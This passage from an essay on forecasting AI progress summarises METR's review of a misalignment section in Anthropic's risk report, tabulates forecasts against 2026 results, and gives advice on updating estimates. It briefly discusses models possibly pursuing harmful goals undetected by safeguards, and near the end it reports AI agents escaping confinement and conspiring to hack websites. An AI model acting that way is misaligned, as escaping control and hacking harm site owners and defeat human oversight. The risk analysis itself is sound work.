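In October, METR had reviewed another part of the same risk report, which covered the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report's evidence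 fell far short of ruling out harmful goals, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their own evidence was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The argument that risk is low because models lack certain abilities becomes weaker with each new model. It depends on tests that can show those abilities are missing, and testers are running short of such tests.

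### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters predicted scores on ordinary benchmarks fairly well in 2025. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts with the scores AI systems reached. On the original FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, the forecast was almost exactly right. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low.

The record for open problems is shorter and more mixed. When Epoch AI launched the pilot of its open problems in early 2026, it thought it likely that AI would "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. This prediction came true within months, although "soon" is too vague to score. A more precise forecast comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked for the total on 1 May 2026. The answer was one or none. Forecasters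 had put about 29% on two and 8% on more than two, which leaves about 63% for the correct answer.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking score (Cybench), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI's open problems solved by AI by 1 May 2026 | One or none (about 63% likely) | One or none |
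| Speedup of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | November 2026 |

The forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team, who also study AI progress for a living, hadn't expected a substantial speedup either.

The Riemann forecast was the worst miss. Even if forecasters had been certain that a proof would come within nine years, with every week equally likely, they would have given it only about a 1 in 470 chance of coming the following week, as it did. A list this short can't show that forecasters are always too cautious, and on the Metaculus question they erred the other way, giving too much weight to solutions that hadn't come by May. But every large error in the table is an underestimate, and two of the underestimates are in dangerous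 fields, hacking and AI research.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* put the chance at 49% by the end of 2027. The question counts only problems in the top tier of Epoch AI's list, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't have resolved it. It also describes the tiers as levels of difficulty, although they measure how notable a solution would be. Anyone who read the 49% as the chance of a major breakthrough by AI would have been badly misled.

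### How to update a forecast

When a model solves an open problem, a forecaster should first check how the testers graded the solution and how close the nearest earlier work was. If the result holds up, the model has the ability at the reported cost, and the forecaster should sharply raise their estimate of what AI can do on that kind of problem. They should raise their estimate for a dangerous field only as far as the evidence shows that the ability transfers to it, which is a lot for an attack on encryption and little for a biological weapon. Only a few companies and states can afford a result that costs $15 million today, but the forecaster should also estimate when it will cost $15,000.

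A failure justifies a smaller change to a forecast than a success does, and only for the model, budget and procedure that the testers used. It is stronger evidence if the same setup reliably solves similar problems, because poor elicitation is then a less likely explanation. Forecasters should also set a date after which they stop relying on the result. The next major model release is a reasonable choice, since GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures on which its predecessors had scored zero.

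After a sudden jump, forecasters should first find out what changed. The cause could be a better model, a bigger budget, a method that happens to solve many related problems, or a company publishing months of work on one day. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to assume that the ability is real and existed some time before the announcement. Testers should immediately rerun the harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, using the strongest model they can get and a generous budget.

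The size of the update depends on how much more likely the jump would be if the danger were close. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to replace rare weapons experts within a year, and thinks the jump would be three times as likely if that were true as if it were false. The forecaster's estimate should rise to 25%. If the forecaster thinks the jump would be equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

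It helps to write these numbers down before the results arrive. Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents escaped their confinement and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved Millennium problems. Both happened in 2026, and he complains that many people responded by choosing a new event to wait for. A forecaster who has recorded in advance that a certain score means 25% will find it harder to change the standard afterward.
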